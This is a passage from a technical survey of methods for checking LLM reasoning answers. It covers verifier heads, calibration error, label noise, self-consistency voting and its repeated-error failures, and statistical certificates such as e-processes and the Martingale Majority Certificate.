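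OTV was less reliable at picking a single trace. The highest-scoring of 128 Qwen3-4B traces was right on 73.4 percent of the 2024 problems and 53.9 percent of the 2025 problems, both below the unweighted vote. Math-Shepherd, an older process verifier, did better on both sets, at 73.6 percent and 66.5 percent.

Zhuang and colleagues also report that OTV can save up to 90 percent of the tokens by stopping weak traces early. At an average of 6,000 tokens each, 128 full traces use 768,000 tokens. Dropping the lower-scoring half every 300 tokens reduces this to about 80,000, with 254 calls to the verifier. But it also reduces Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the 2024 problems to 67.0 percent, from 83.3 percent with the full weighted vote. Both token use and accuracy are then closer to those of a single trace than to those of the full vote.

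Yu and colleagues tested TrajSelector by having it choose one of 32 traces from Qwen3-8B for each of 260 problems from six competition sets. The chosen trace was right for 137 problems, compared with 124 for majority voting, 127 for the best of seven separate verifiers, and 168 for a perfect selector. Most of those verifiers had about 7 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as TrajSelector's scoring model. Averaged over the six sets, TrajSelector beat voting by 4.6 percentage points. Random selection has the same expected accuracy for any number of traces, so the variation in its reported average, from 43.6 to 46.4 percent across group sizes of 5 to 32 traces, gives an idea of the noise. TrajSelector's lead is larger than that 2.8-point range, though not by much, and it also came first at each of the other group sizes.

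### Predicting the outcome of an unfinished trace

A future-outcome predictor typically learns from the fraction of a prefix's sampled continuations that succeed, and that fraction depends on the model that writes them. Take the first two steps of the card problem, which count 90 cards at the start and 32 water cards after the loss. Suppose a stronger model reaches 33 in nine of ten continuations, while a weaker model often fails to subtract the lost cards from the total and reaches 33 in only three of ten. The same prefix has a value of 0.9 for the first model and 0.3 for the second. A process verifier should give the prefix the same high score in both cases, because both steps are correct.

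The value can also change while the model stays the same, for example if the length limit is lower or the sampling is more random. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) makes the same distinction for models that score how well a response matches human preferences. The expected final score of a partial response depends on the policy that continues it, and does not measure the quality of the partial response itself.

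Sampled labels are also noisy. With eight continuations and a true value of 0.5, the standard error is 0.18, so a label of 0.25 or 0.75 would not be unusual. Sampling more continuations reduces the noise, but the compute required grows quickly because every prefix of every training trace needs its own set.

One can train a future-outcome predictor with less compute by giving every token of a trace the label of its final answer and training the head to predict that label at each token. Zhuang and colleagues prove that under squared error, the best prediction at each point is then the chance that the model will go on to reach the right answer. Each trace supplies only one continuation for each of its prefixes, but over many traces the head averages the outcomes of similar prefixes. The verifier of Cobbe and colleagues, which makes a prediction at every token, is a future-outcome predictor.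 At the last token nothing remains to be written, so the future-outcome predictor and the outcome head estimate the same thing.

OTV uses a different label. It starts at 0.5 and moves in a straight line to 1 for a right trace or 0 for a wrong one. For token t of a trace with T tokens, the label is

c_t = 0.5 + (y − 0.5) · t/T.

Halfway through a trace, the label is 0.75 if the answer is right and 0.25 if it is wrong. If all traces are equally long and 60 percent of those that share a given midpoint succeed, the best prediction at that midpoint is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.55. An OTV score in the middle of a trace is therefore not a probability of success. The label also favours short solutions. At token 3,000, a right trace has a label of 0.75 if it ends at token 6,000, but only 0.625 if it ends at token 12,000. Zhuang and colleagues found that this ramp gave slightly better votes than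 constant labels.

A head trained only at the end of a trace shouldn't be applied in the middle. In Nikulkov's experiments, ordinary preference models compared two half-finished responses correctly only 48 to 60 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. Adding loss terms that tie each intermediate score to the next score and to the final one raised this to 88.9 percent for the largest model. The ordinary models did poorly because nothing in their training constrains the intermediate scores. The same is true of an outcome head trained only at the end, although it predicts correctness rather than preference.

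Future-outcome predictors can help find errors, because the predicted chance of success tends to fall after a mistake, but they do this less well than verifiers trained on step labels. Nikulkov trained an 8-billion-parameter version on mathematics problems using only answer labels. Its average F1 score on ProcessBench, the benchmark for finding the first error, was 44.9, compared with 78.3 for a verifier trained on step labels. That verifier was also nine times larger, so the labels account for only part of the gap.

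### Calibration error

A probability is calibrated if, among all traces given 0.7, about 70 percent are right. The usual measure of how far a head falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the predictions into bins, takes the gap between the average prediction and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of predictions:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |conf_b − acc_b|.

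The earlier head gave five right traces scores of 0.95 to 0.99 and five wrong ones scores of 0.90 to 0.94. With bins of width 0.1, all ten fall into one bin with an average score of 0.945 and an accuracy of 0.5, so the ECE is 0.445. With bins of width 0.05, the right and wrong traces fall into separate bins, and the ECE rises to 0.475. The head that gives all ten traces 0.5 has an ECE of zero, so a low ECE alone doesn't make a head useful.

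The Brier score doesn't use bins. It averages the squared difference between each prediction and its label. It is 0.25 for the constant head and 0.42 for the other head, even though the second head ranks the traces perfectly. Even a calibrated head usually has a Brier score above zero, because some outcomes remain uncertain.

Selecting the highest-scoring trace can make calibration worse, since the highest of many scores is likely to be an overestimate. Kim and colleagues used a small network that reads each answer's hidden state to choose among 64 samples. The expected calibration error of the chosen answers was 0.185 on the MATH dataset, 0.301 on AIME problems and 0.419 on Omni-MATH. Their own verifier, which considers all 64 answers together, including the share of samples that agree with each answer, reduced these errors to 0.132, 0.075 and 0.130. Its score therefore depends partly on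 agreement between samples.

The proportion of right traces in the training data also affects the head's scores. Yu and colleagues discarded right traces until they had equal numbers of right and wrong ones, a common way to stop a classifier from favouring the larger class. A head trained on such data gives 0.5 to a trace with no distinguishing features. If three quarters of the traces in use are right, such a trace has a 75 percent chance of being right, so the score is too low. On a harder set where only a quarter are right, the same score is too high.

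### Overconfident process verifiers and a correction

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, tested whether process verifiers' scores can be used as probabilities of eventually reaching the right answer. They sampled traces from several models, continued every prefix many times, and compared the verifier's score with the fraction of continuations that reached the right answer. The two verifiers they show in detail, Qwen-PRM and Shepherd-PRM, both tended to overestimate that fraction. The errors were larger for weaker generators and for AIME problems, which were unlike the verifiers' training data. Some errors were close to 1, meaning the verifier was almost certain of success where the model almost always failed.

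Park and colleagues note that a verifier has no information about which model will continue the trace, so some error is unavoidable. If the verifier was trained to judge soundness, a high score on a correct prefix may be the right output, and the mistake would be to read the score as a forecast of what a weak model will do next.

Overestimates matter when the scores decide how much computation to spend. If each trace succeeds with probability p, the number of samples needed to get at least one right answer with probability C is

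N = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p),

rounded up. For C = 0.95, a verifier that reports p = 0.5 calls for 5 samples. If the true value is 0.1, the right number is 29, and with 5 samples the chance of at least one right answer is only 41 percent.

Temperature scaling, a standard way to correct a classifier, divides the sum inside the sigmoid by the same constant for all inputs. Park and colleagues found it inadequate for the verifier, perhaps because a single constant can't correct a bias that varies with the difficulty of the problem. They replaced the verifier's output layer with one that predicts several quantiles of the success probability, such as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, and trained it on the measured fractions. For quantile β, the loss is β times the shortfall if the prediction is too low and 1 − β times the excess if it is too high. At β = 0.1, the loss penalizes an overestimate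 nine times as much as an underestimate of the same size. The prediction that minimizes the loss is therefore a cautious value that the true success probability exceeds about 90 percent of the time.

Park and colleagues report that this correction gave small calibration errors, below those of the baselines. They also report that using the cautious estimates to set the number of samples reduced computation without lowering accuracy. The correction is specific to the generator whose continuations supplied the data. The 90 percent is a training target and isn't guaranteed to hold for new questions.

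This method doesn't carry over to finished traces, as Park and colleagues imply when they say that it depends on success still being uncertain. A finished trace's answer is either right or wrong, so its outcome is 1 or 0. The 10th percentile of this outcome is 0 if the chance of a wrong answer is above 10 percent and 1 if it is below, so it can't provide a cautious probability in between.

### Errors in the labels

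An outcome head learns to predict the grader's output, which is sometimes wrong. A grading program has to find the final answer in the text and check whether it equals the reference. In the card problem, a trace might end with "a 33% chance", which a program could read as 0.33 and reject. Another might end with "33, rounded from 33.33", and a program that takes the last number would reject that correct answer too.

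These mistakes shift the probabilities in a predictable way. Suppose the grader rejects a share e of the right answers and accepts a share a of the wrong ones. For traces whose true chance of being right is q, the head learns

q(1 − e) + (1 − q)a.

With q = 0.9, e = 0.1 and a = 0.02, this is 0.81. Here the head's score is too low, so some correct answers are rejected. The opposite error is more dangerous for a certificate. If the grader marks certain wrong answers as right, the head learns to score them highly, and a calibration set graded by the same program will not count them as false accepts.

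Matching answers to a reference solution is harder outside mathematics, where many answers are sentences or plans. In *Reasoning with Confidence*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) used DeepSeek-R1 to grade such answers. They checked the same model as a judge of individual steps, and it agreed with human labels on 87 to 99 percent of them, depending on the dataset. A similar rate of disagreement on final answers would equal or exceed the error allowed by a certificate that aims for a 1 percent error rate.

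### Cues other than the reasoning

A head can predict its labels well without evaluating the solution. Suppose half of the questions are easy, with 90 percent of traces right, and half are hard, with 10 percent right. A head that uses only the question, and gives 0.9 to every easy one and 0.1 to every hard one, is perfectly calibrated. If ties count as half, it also ranks a random right trace above a random wrong one 90 percent of the time. But it gives all traces for the same question the same score, so its scores can't be used to choose between two conflicting answers. If only answers to the easy questions are accepted, 10 percent of them will still be wrong, and no stricter threshold will reduce that share. Comparing the scores of right and wrong traces for the same question reveals this weakness.

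Some evidence suggests that verifiers rely on such shortcuts. Cobbe and colleagues found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. They suggest that the verifier may often use "relatively coarse heuristics" to separate one generator's good solutions from its bad ones. Their verifier also became less useful when choosing among more than 400 solutions per problem, which they attribute to wrong solutions that it scores highly. Length is an obvious cue because traces that go wrong are often longer. When Zhuang and colleagues gave every token the final label, the resulting verifier was biased towards shorter traces.

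### New generators and new subjects

Shortcuts that work for one generator may fail for another. Weighting the vote with AceMath-RM-7B, the separate outcome verifier in the table above, gave worse results than an unweighted vote in three of the four columns. Heads that read hidden states have a more basic limitation, because the numbers in a hidden state have no fixed meaning from one model to the next. A new generator therefore normally needs a newly trained head, even when it is a new version that writes in much the same style.

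Heads that read a generator's internal signals may transfer better between subjects than process verifiers do. Ni and colleagues trained heads with fewer than 10 million parameters to judge individual steps, using traces for 10,800 mathematics problems. The inputs were the generator's attention weights and the probabilities it gave to candidate tokens. They report that the heads also worked on planning and general-knowledge questions, where they matched or beat process verifiers hundreds of times larger. They argue that process verifiers overfit to the reasoning patterns of one subject, while signs of uncertainty inside a model are more general. The step-level results call for some caution because DeepSeek-R1 supplied both the reference labels for those tests and the training labels for one version of the heads. That version could have learned patterns in how DeepSeek-R1 labels steps, which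 would give it an advantage over the other verifiers.

### Confidence instead of correctness

A head that reads a model's internal states may be measuring how firmly the model has settled on an answer. That would explain much of its success, because models are usually right more often when they are sure. It would also mean the head fails on confident mistakes. If a model writes 90 + 14 = 104 without doubt, its hidden states at the final answer, 31, may look much like those of a correct trace, and the head would give that answer a high score.

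Ni and colleagues use features designed to measure the model's uncertainty. It is less clear whether heads on hidden states also rely on uncertainty. In one example from Kim and colleagues, only one of 16 samples had the right answer. Their verifier identified it, while a weighted vote suppressed it because no other sample agreed. This suggests that the verifier had learned something beyond how common an answer was, but it may still have relied on uncertainty, since a lone right answer can come from a trace in which the model's uncertainty was unusually low.

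Testing the head on questions where the model usually gives the same wrong answer and occasionally the right one can show whether it predicts correctness or only reflects the model's confidence. If it predicts correctness, it should score the rare right traces above the common wrong ones. High average accuracy isn't enough to show this, because on most questions the model can solve, its confident answers are also right.

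## Agreement among sampled answers as evidence of correctness

An outcome head scores one trace at a time and must be trained on labelled traces, whereas self-consistency needs only more samples from the same model. The vote count for an answer estimates how likely the model is to give it. How well this indicates correctness depends on how often the model's most likely answer is wrong.

### The voting procedure

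The procedure samples N traces for one problem, with some randomness so that the traces differ. A program extracts the final answer from each trace and normalises it by converting equivalent forms, such as 0.5 and 1/2, into one. It then counts the answers and returns the most common one with its share of the votes. Ties need a rule, such as a random choice, and so do traces without a readable answer, which are usually left out of the count.

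Poor normalisation can change which answer wins. Suppose five traces for the card problem end in "33", "33%", "33 percent", "31" and "31". A program that compares the text as written finds two votes for 31 and one for each of the others, so it returns the wrong answer. If it removes the units first, 33 wins with 60 percent of the votes.

Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, measured how much the rules for extracting answers matter. On 500 problems from the MATH dataset, they replaced a mathematical parser with a rule that reads only the last boxed expression. This left 36.5 percent of the outputs without a usable answer and lowered voting accuracy from 54.9 to 37.4 percent. In another collection, 22.6 percent of the outputs were invalid. Counting these as one shared wrong answer instead of abstentions changed accuracy by up to 49 points, because they formed a large block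 of identical votes. A threshold on the vote share is therefore meaningful only for the extraction rules used when it was set.

### When voting finds the right answer

Take a question with two possible answers and five independent samples, each right with probability p. The vote is right if at least three samples are, which has the probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

For p = 0.6 this is 0.68, and for p = 0.4 it is 0.32. More samples push the two cases further apart.

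| Number of samples | Vote is right if p = 0.6 | Vote is right if p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

With more than two possible answers, the right one can win without a majority if the wrong votes are spread out. Gui and colleagues give the example of a vote among 9 answers drawn at random from 20 stored answers, 8 of which are right. The vote is right 20.5 percent of the time if the 12 wrong answers are all the same, and 97.8 percent of the time if they are all different. A single sample is right 40 percent of the time in both cases, so single-sample accuracy alone doesn't determine whether voting helps.

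As the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the modal answer, the one the model is most likely to give, and that answer's share of the votes approaches its probability under the model. Further samples soon add little accuracy. On SuperGPQA, a large set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, going from 9 to 17 votes raised the accuracy of four models by 0.2 to 0.6 points. Sequential certificates, the subject of the next section, can bound the chance of misidentifying the modal answer, but the modal answer itself may be incorrect.

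Suppose a model answers questions that each have two possible answers. It is right 80 percent of the time on 90 percent of the questions, and 20 percent of the time on the other 10 percent. A single answer is right 74 percent of the time. When five samples all agree, their answer is right 89.9 percent of the time, and when fifty agree, 90.0 percent. Almost all the remaining errors are on questions where the model's most common answer is wrong. More samples from the same model can't reduce this error, because they agree just as often on those questions as on the others.

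### Errors that repeat in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors of this kind in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if the model's greedy answer (generated with randomness switched off) and 15 random samples all mean the same thing. Two answers mean the same thing if a language model trained to recognise implication classifies each as implying the other. They call all other wrong answers inconsistent errors.

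This definition is strict. A model that gives the same wrong answer with 90 percent probability will repeat it 15 times in a row only about 21 percent of the time. Most such cases therefore count as inconsistent errors, even though a vote would almost always return the wrong answer.

Tan and colleagues tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on short factual questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. As models grow, self-consistent errors therefore make up more of the total, and agreement detects a smaller fraction of mistakes. For example, if a larger model makes 100 inconsistent errors instead of 300 but still makes 100 self-consistent ones, the self-consistent share rises from 25 to 50 percent.

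They also tested four types of error detector on four models and two datasets. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector assigns a higher risk score to a randomly chosen wrong answer than to a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. The table shows averages over the eight combinations of model and dataset.

| Detector | Evidence it uses | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
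|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Average log-probability of the tokens in the answer | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | The model's own verdict on its answer | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | How much the meaning varies across ten samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe | The model's hidden state at the last token | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Probe plus a probe on a second model | Hidden states of both models | 0.94 | 0.86 |

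Semantic entropy, the detector based on agreement, did worse than guessing on self-consistent errors. By definition, the sampled answers all agree when the model makes one of these errors, but they vary for some questions it gets right, so the detector tends to rate the errors as more likely to be correct.

The probe is a small outcome head, so its results bear on whether such heads predict correctness or only reflect the model's confidence. It was less accurate on self-consistent errors but still did well above guessing, which suggests that it detects more than confidence. But the test compared answers to different questions, so the probe may have partly learned which questions are hard. It also did worse, at 0.75 on average, when trained on questions from the other dataset.

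The second-model probe scores the hidden state of another language model after that model processes the question and the first model's answer. The final score is a weighted average of this probe's score and the score from the first model's own probe. Tan and colleagues tried this because different models seldom shared self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one. When Qwen2.5-7B answered science questions, adding a 3-billion-parameter second model raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.825 to at most 0.845, and adding Llama-3.1-70B raised it to 0.879. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best weight for the first model's own probe was zero. Much of the benefit may therefore come from using a second model that has more knowledge, which isn't an option when the model being checked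 is already the strongest available.

### Consistent errors in stronger models

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions, most of them from professional exams. They varied each question, for example by rewording it, translating it or reordering the options, and scored the consistency of each model's answers from 0 to 1. This differs from resampling an unchanged question, but it relies on the same assumption that a stable answer is more likely to be right.

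The models were wrong on 8.7 percent of 23,170 observations, and 60 percent of these errors had a consistency of 0.8 or more. In 77.7 percent of those consistent errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant. Accepting only answers with a consistency of at least 0.8 would keep 89.7 percent of answers and lower the error rate among them (the selective risk) to 5.8 percent. That is a useful reduction of about a third, but most of the errors would still be accepted. Requiring perfect consistency barely helps, because consistent errors would still make up 5.05 percent of all observations, compared with 5.24 percent at the lower threshold.

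A second model offered less protection here than Tan and colleagues' results suggest. Both models were consistently wrong on 159 of the 4,264 items they shared. If their errors were independent, the expected number of items on which both were wrong, consistently or not, would be only about 45.

Samples from a single model can agree on a wrong answer even if they are independent. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a model gives each wrong answer to a question and simulated independent votes with those frequencies. They then compared the agreement in the simulated votes with the agreement in real votes that went wrong. They used AIME problems and GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. For five open models, the simulation reproduced essentially all of the agreement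 on both sets. For the GPT-4.1 family, it reproduced 81 to 93 percent on GPQA Diamond and 59 to 78 percent on AIME. The remainder may be due to differences in wording, since the GPT-4.1 data came from 53 people who each wrote their own prompts.

A stable preference for one wrong answer is thus enough to explain most false agreement, though the analysis doesn't explain where the preference comes from. The paper sums up agreement as "graded evidence, not certification". In the GPT-4.1 data, agreement separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.85.

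### When voting lowers accuracy

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) compares the expected accuracy of a 64-sample vote with that of a single sample on each GPQA Diamond question, using at least 64 answers per question from two small models. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6 percent of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7 percent for Llama-3-8B, but it raised average accuracy from 34.2 to 36.9 percent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent for Llama.

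Both results can hold because the losses are mostly smaller than the gains. Suppose a model attempts ten problems. On six of them, it is right 15 percent of the time and its most common answer is wrong. On the other four, it is right 60 percent of the time. A single sample is then right 33 percent of the time on average. A large vote is almost always wrong on the first six problems and right on the other four, so its accuracy is about 40 percent. Voting lowers accuracy by about 15 percentage points on each of the six problems but raises it by about 40 points on each of the other four. The share of problems that voting harms therefore overstates the harm to a user who wants the most right answers. For certification, the greater concern is that the wrong answers may come with high agreement.

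Bahuguna grouped the problems by the modal answer's share of the votes and checked how often that answer was right.

| Share of votes for the modal answer | Qwen2.5-7B right | Llama-3-8B right |
|---|---|---|
| 25 to 50% | 33.9% (56 problems) | 30.4% (79 problems) |
| 50 to 75% | 27.7% (83 problems) | 33.3% (84 problems) |
| 75 to 100% | 52.5% (59 problems) | 28.6% (35 problems) |

Accepting only answers with at least 75 percent agreement would give a selective risk of 47.5 percent for Qwen and 71.4 percent for Llama. Qwen's highest-agreement group was still clearly more accurate than its other groups, so agreement carried some information about correctness. The differences between Llama's groups could be noise, given the group sizes. Llama's single-sample accuracy was also close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, which leaves little signal for any check to detect.

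Agreement in a small first sample didn't show when to stop voting either. Bahuguna drew eight answers, returned the most frequent one if it had at least 75 percent of the votes, and otherwise voted with 64. For Qwen, this used 63 percent of the samples needed to always vote with 64, and accuracy was 36.8 percent instead of 36.9 percent. It didn't correct errors, as one would expect, because both branches return the most frequent answer.

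In principle, better decisions about when to vote could help a lot. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models of about 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH, with five samples per problem. A hypothetical gate that has access to the right answers and decides for each problem whether to vote achieved 109 to 174 percent of the accuracy of always voting, with 23 to 30 percent of the computation. But the gate's accuracy includes problems where a single sample was right by luck, so these figures overstate what a real gate could achieve.

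Most of the evidence of harm comes from small models. Bahuguna tried to repeat his test with three reasoning models but could not evaluate any of them within his budget. The results of Zhang, Gondara and Novikova show that consistent errors persist in far stronger models, though these models make many fewer errors overall.

### Right answers that lose the vote

In a self-consistent error, the right answer never appears, so no method of choosing among the samples can recover it. In other cases, a few traces find the right answer but the others outvote them, as happened on 44 of the 260 problems in the TrajSelector tests described earlier.

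More sampling widens this gap. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 20 percent of the time. With 5 samples, the right answer appears at least once 67 percent of the time and wins the vote 6 percent of the time. With 25 samples, it appears at least once 99.6 percent of the time and wins the vote less than 0.1 percent of the time.

Bahuguna found that Qwen2.5-7B's certainty about its answer did not detectably distinguish right traces from wrong ones on the same problem. He measured certainty as the odds of the option letter a trace chose against the next most likely letter. Traces that disagreed with the modal answer typically had odds as high as the others, with medians of at least several hundred million to one. He then compared how often right and wrong traces for the same problem had odds above about 22,000 to one. The difference was −1.4 percentage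 points, with a 95 percent interval from −5.0 to 2.2. Across different problems, right traces exceeded that level more often, by 5.9 points. A user who pooled all the problems would therefore overestimate how well the odds can settle a disagreement between traces.

Recovering a correct answer that was outvoted requires evidence about the traces themselves. A verifier-weighted vote uses such evidence, and can recover the answer if the verifier scores the rare correct trace highly enough.

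### Agreement between reasoning paths

A vote count ignores everything in the traces except the final answers. Xu, Diao and colleagues built the R2PE benchmark to test whether comparing the reasoning helps to detect wrong answers (*Can We Verify Step by Step for Incorrect Answer Detection?*). It contains about 38,300 questions with five sampled responses each, from six language models and eight datasets. The task is to predict whether the most frequent answer is wrong.

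In one example, the question is about the nationality of the actor who played a Russian hostage taker in the film *Hostage for a Day*. Four responses give American, and one gives the correct answer, Canadian. A majority vote selects American, but the responses contradict each other about who the actor was.

To detect such conflicts, Xu and colleagues use a model that estimates the probability that one sentence implies or contradicts another. For each sentence in one response, they look for the sentence in a second response that supports it best, measured as the probability of implication minus that of contradiction. The sentence with the weakest support sets the score for the pair. The average over all ordered pairs of responses, S, lies between −1 and 1. They convert the number of votes for the modal answer, v out of n, to the same scale and take the mean:

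score = ½ · [(2v − n)/n + S].

For questions with free-form answers, a score below 0 means that the answer is probably wrong. With four votes out of five, the first term is 0.6, so the method rejects the answer if S is below −0.6.

With five votes out of five, the first term is 1. Since S is always above −1, the score can't fall below 0. At this threshold, the method therefore accepts every unanimous answer, however much the traces conflict, and can't detect self-consistent errors. For yes/no and multiple-choice questions, Xu and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.4, so the method can reject a unanimous answer if S is below −0.2.

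The combined score improved F1 by an average of 5.1 points over the vote count. F1 balances how many wrong answers a method flags against how many of its flags are correct. The gain was 4.2 points on GSM8K and was largest, at 7.0 and 9.8 points, on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. On one of those two sets, with responses from GPT-4, the combined score flagged 68 wrong answers that the vote count had accepted, but it also flagged 53 right answers that the vote count had accepted.

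Xu and colleagues examined these 53 false alarms. In 18 cases the sentence-comparison model had made a mistake, and in 14 the traces really did contradict each other although the answer was right. In another 14, some traces contained additional correct information, and in the last 7 the traces reached the answer by different valid routes. Those 7 cases conflict with the original argument for self-consistency, which is that an answer is more credible if different lines of reasoning lead to it. If two traces contradict each other, at least one contains a false statement, but traces can also differ without either being wrong, and the score doesn't reliably distinguish these situations. Agreement between traces also can't prove an answer right, because they may all share a false premise.

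### Deriving the answer from the trace alone

A vote also doesn't test whether each trace supports its own answer. One test is to remove the answer, give the rest of the trace to another model, and compare the answer that model derives with the stated one. A trace whose stated answer contradicts its steps would fail this test.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, use a related measure called sufficiency of reasoning. They delete the answer from the trace and have a reader model, GPT-4o-mini, answer twice, once from the trace alone and once from the trace and the question. The trace is sufficient if the two answers match. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with rewards for correct final answers on 40 reasoning tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17 of them. On a matrix manipulation task, accuracy could improve while the traces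 shrank to vague plans. A user who rejected every insufficient trace would discard correct answers in such cases.

An answer can pass either test and still be wrong. In the card problem, a reader who sees only the faulty trace would compute 32/104 and get 31, as the original model did. The test is useful mainly alongside a step certificate, because it checks that the stated answer follows from the steps the certificate covers. Comparing answers with and without the question could also expose a misreading. If a trace ends at 40 − 8 = 32, a reader without the question would answer 32, while a reader with the question might notice that the answer should be a percentage, provided that reader understands the question better than the first model did. Yu and colleagues call the measure permissive, since a trace can pass without containing every necessary step.

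They also cut each trace short at different points and measured how much this changed the probability of the model's final answer. On 18 of the 40 tasks, the trained model's answer hardly depended on the trace. This weakens the case for voting on such tasks, because traces that reach the same answer are not separate derivations of it if the model settles on that answer before writing out the steps.

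## Statistical certificates for the most frequent answer

The answer that leads a vote among a few samples may not be the one the model gives most often. If the model gives the same answer almost every time, ten samples are enough to identify it, but if two answers are nearly tied, hundreds may not be enough. Ordinary significance tests aren't valid if we keep sampling until the lead looks clear and then stop.

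### Why early stopping breaks an ordinary test

Suppose a model answers 31 to the card problem exactly half the time, and someone tests whether 31 has a majority. An ordinary test at the 5 percent level fixes the number of samples in advance. With 20 samples, 31 must get at least 15 votes to pass the test, which happens 2.1 percent of the time.

Now suppose the tester checks the votes after every sample and stops at the first result that would be significant for that number of samples. Five votes out of five would be enough to stop, as would seven out of eight or nine out of 11. The chance of stopping wrongly within the first 20 samples is 9.9 percent, about twice the stated level. It approaches 100 percent if sampling continues indefinitely, because each new sample is another chance to reach significance by luck.

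Abraham Wald's sequential test from 1945 allows a check after every sample, but it tests one fixed answer and compares two rates that the tester must set beforehand. Singh and Chowdhury (2026) point out in *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* that a vote doesn't meet these conditions. The leading answer can change during sampling, so the test has to start again on a different answer. Their version of Wald's test also estimates the two rates from the samples it examines. It worked well in their experiments, but its stated error level was no longer proven.

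### Evidence as a gambler's capital

An e-process measures the evidence against a hypothesis as samples arrive, and it stays valid whenever sampling stops. It behaves like the capital of a gambler who bets against the hypothesis. The capital starts at 1 and never becomes negative, and if the hypothesis is true, no bet has a positive expected profit. By Ville's inequality (1939), the chance that the capital ever reaches u is then at most 1/u. For example, if the hypothesis is true and the gambler quits on reaching 20, the expected capital is still at most 1, so the chance of reaching 20 is at most 1/20.

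Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026), in *Realized versus Population Reliability*, describe a simple test of this kind. A pilot sample selects a candidate answer. The hypothesis to be refuted is that the candidate's probability p is at most one half. The gambler then stakes half of the capital on each new sample, so the evidence is multiplied by 1.5 if the sample agrees with the candidate and by 0.5 if it doesn't. The expected multiplier is

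1.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 + p,

which is at most 1 whenever the hypothesis is true.

At an error level of 0.05, the threshold is 1/0.05 = 20. Seven agreeing samples in a row bring the evidence to 17.1 and eight bring it to 25.6, so eight are enough. One disagreeing sample raises the total required to 11, and two raise it to 13. The pilot samples don't count as evidence, because an answer chosen for leading in the pilot tends to do better there than in new samples.

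Now suppose the model fails to subtract the lost cards every time. The pilot selects 31, the next eight samples agree, and the test certifies 31. A model that always gives the correct answer, 33, would also need eight samples. The test is working correctly, because it checks only whether an answer has a majority, and 31 does. It will certify most self-consistent errors, described in the previous section, just as quickly.

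The size of the bet affects only the cost. For an answer with probability p, the best stake is 2p − 1 of the capital. The logarithm of the evidence then grows on average by

D = p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p))

per sample, so reaching 20 takes about ln(20)/D samples. That is 8 samples for p = 0.9, 36 for p = 0.7 and 149 for p = 0.6. Staking half is too much for a narrow majority, since the evidence tends to shrink if p is below 0.63. Because p is unknown, Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe average the capital of five gamblers who stake between 10 and 50 percent. The average is still a valid e-process, but it needs ten agreeing samples in a row instead of eight.

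### What the published methods certify

An answer can be the mode without a majority, so the betting test is stricter than necessary for certifying the mode. *Certified Self-Consistency* (Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, 2025) introduced the Martingale Majority Certificate (MMC), which doesn't require a majority despite its name. It tests whether the leading answer is more likely than the runner-up, and also more likely than all the answers below the runner-up combined. An answer with a probability of 45 percent can pass if the other two have 30 and 25 percent.

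MMC uses one e-process to compare the leading answer with the runner-up and another to compare it with all the remaining answers. Before each new sample, it identifies the leader and runner-up from the earlier samples. A vote for the leader raises both measures of evidence, a vote for the runner-up lowers the first, and a vote for any other answer lowers the second. Sampling stops when both measures reach 1/ε, where ε is the error level. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan state that the returned answer differs from the most likely one with probability at most ε, assuming that the samples are independent given the prompt and that there is a single most likely answer. Their proof covers the case where the hypothesis under test is true in every round. It doesn't directly address what happens when the leader changes and the accumulated evidence carries over to the new leader.

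They estimate the number of samples as

N ≈ 2(p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)² · ln(1/ε),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two leading answers. At ε = 0.05, this gives about 60 samples for probabilities of 60 and 30 percent, but about 540 for 50 and 40 percent. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH dataset, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used an average of 74.9 samples at ε = 0.1 with a limit of 100. Its accuracy was 62.2 percent, the same as with all 100 samples. Raising ε to 0.4 saved fewer than two samples per problem, perhaps because many problems reached the limit either way.

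MMC can't reliably certify the most likely answer when the wrong answers are scattered. If one answer has a probability of 30 percent and fourteen others have 5 percent each, the first is six times as likely as any rival, but MMC can't reliably certify it because the thirteen rivals other than the runner-up add up to 65 percent. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) certifies only that an answer is the unique mode, so the rivals' combined probability doesn't matter.

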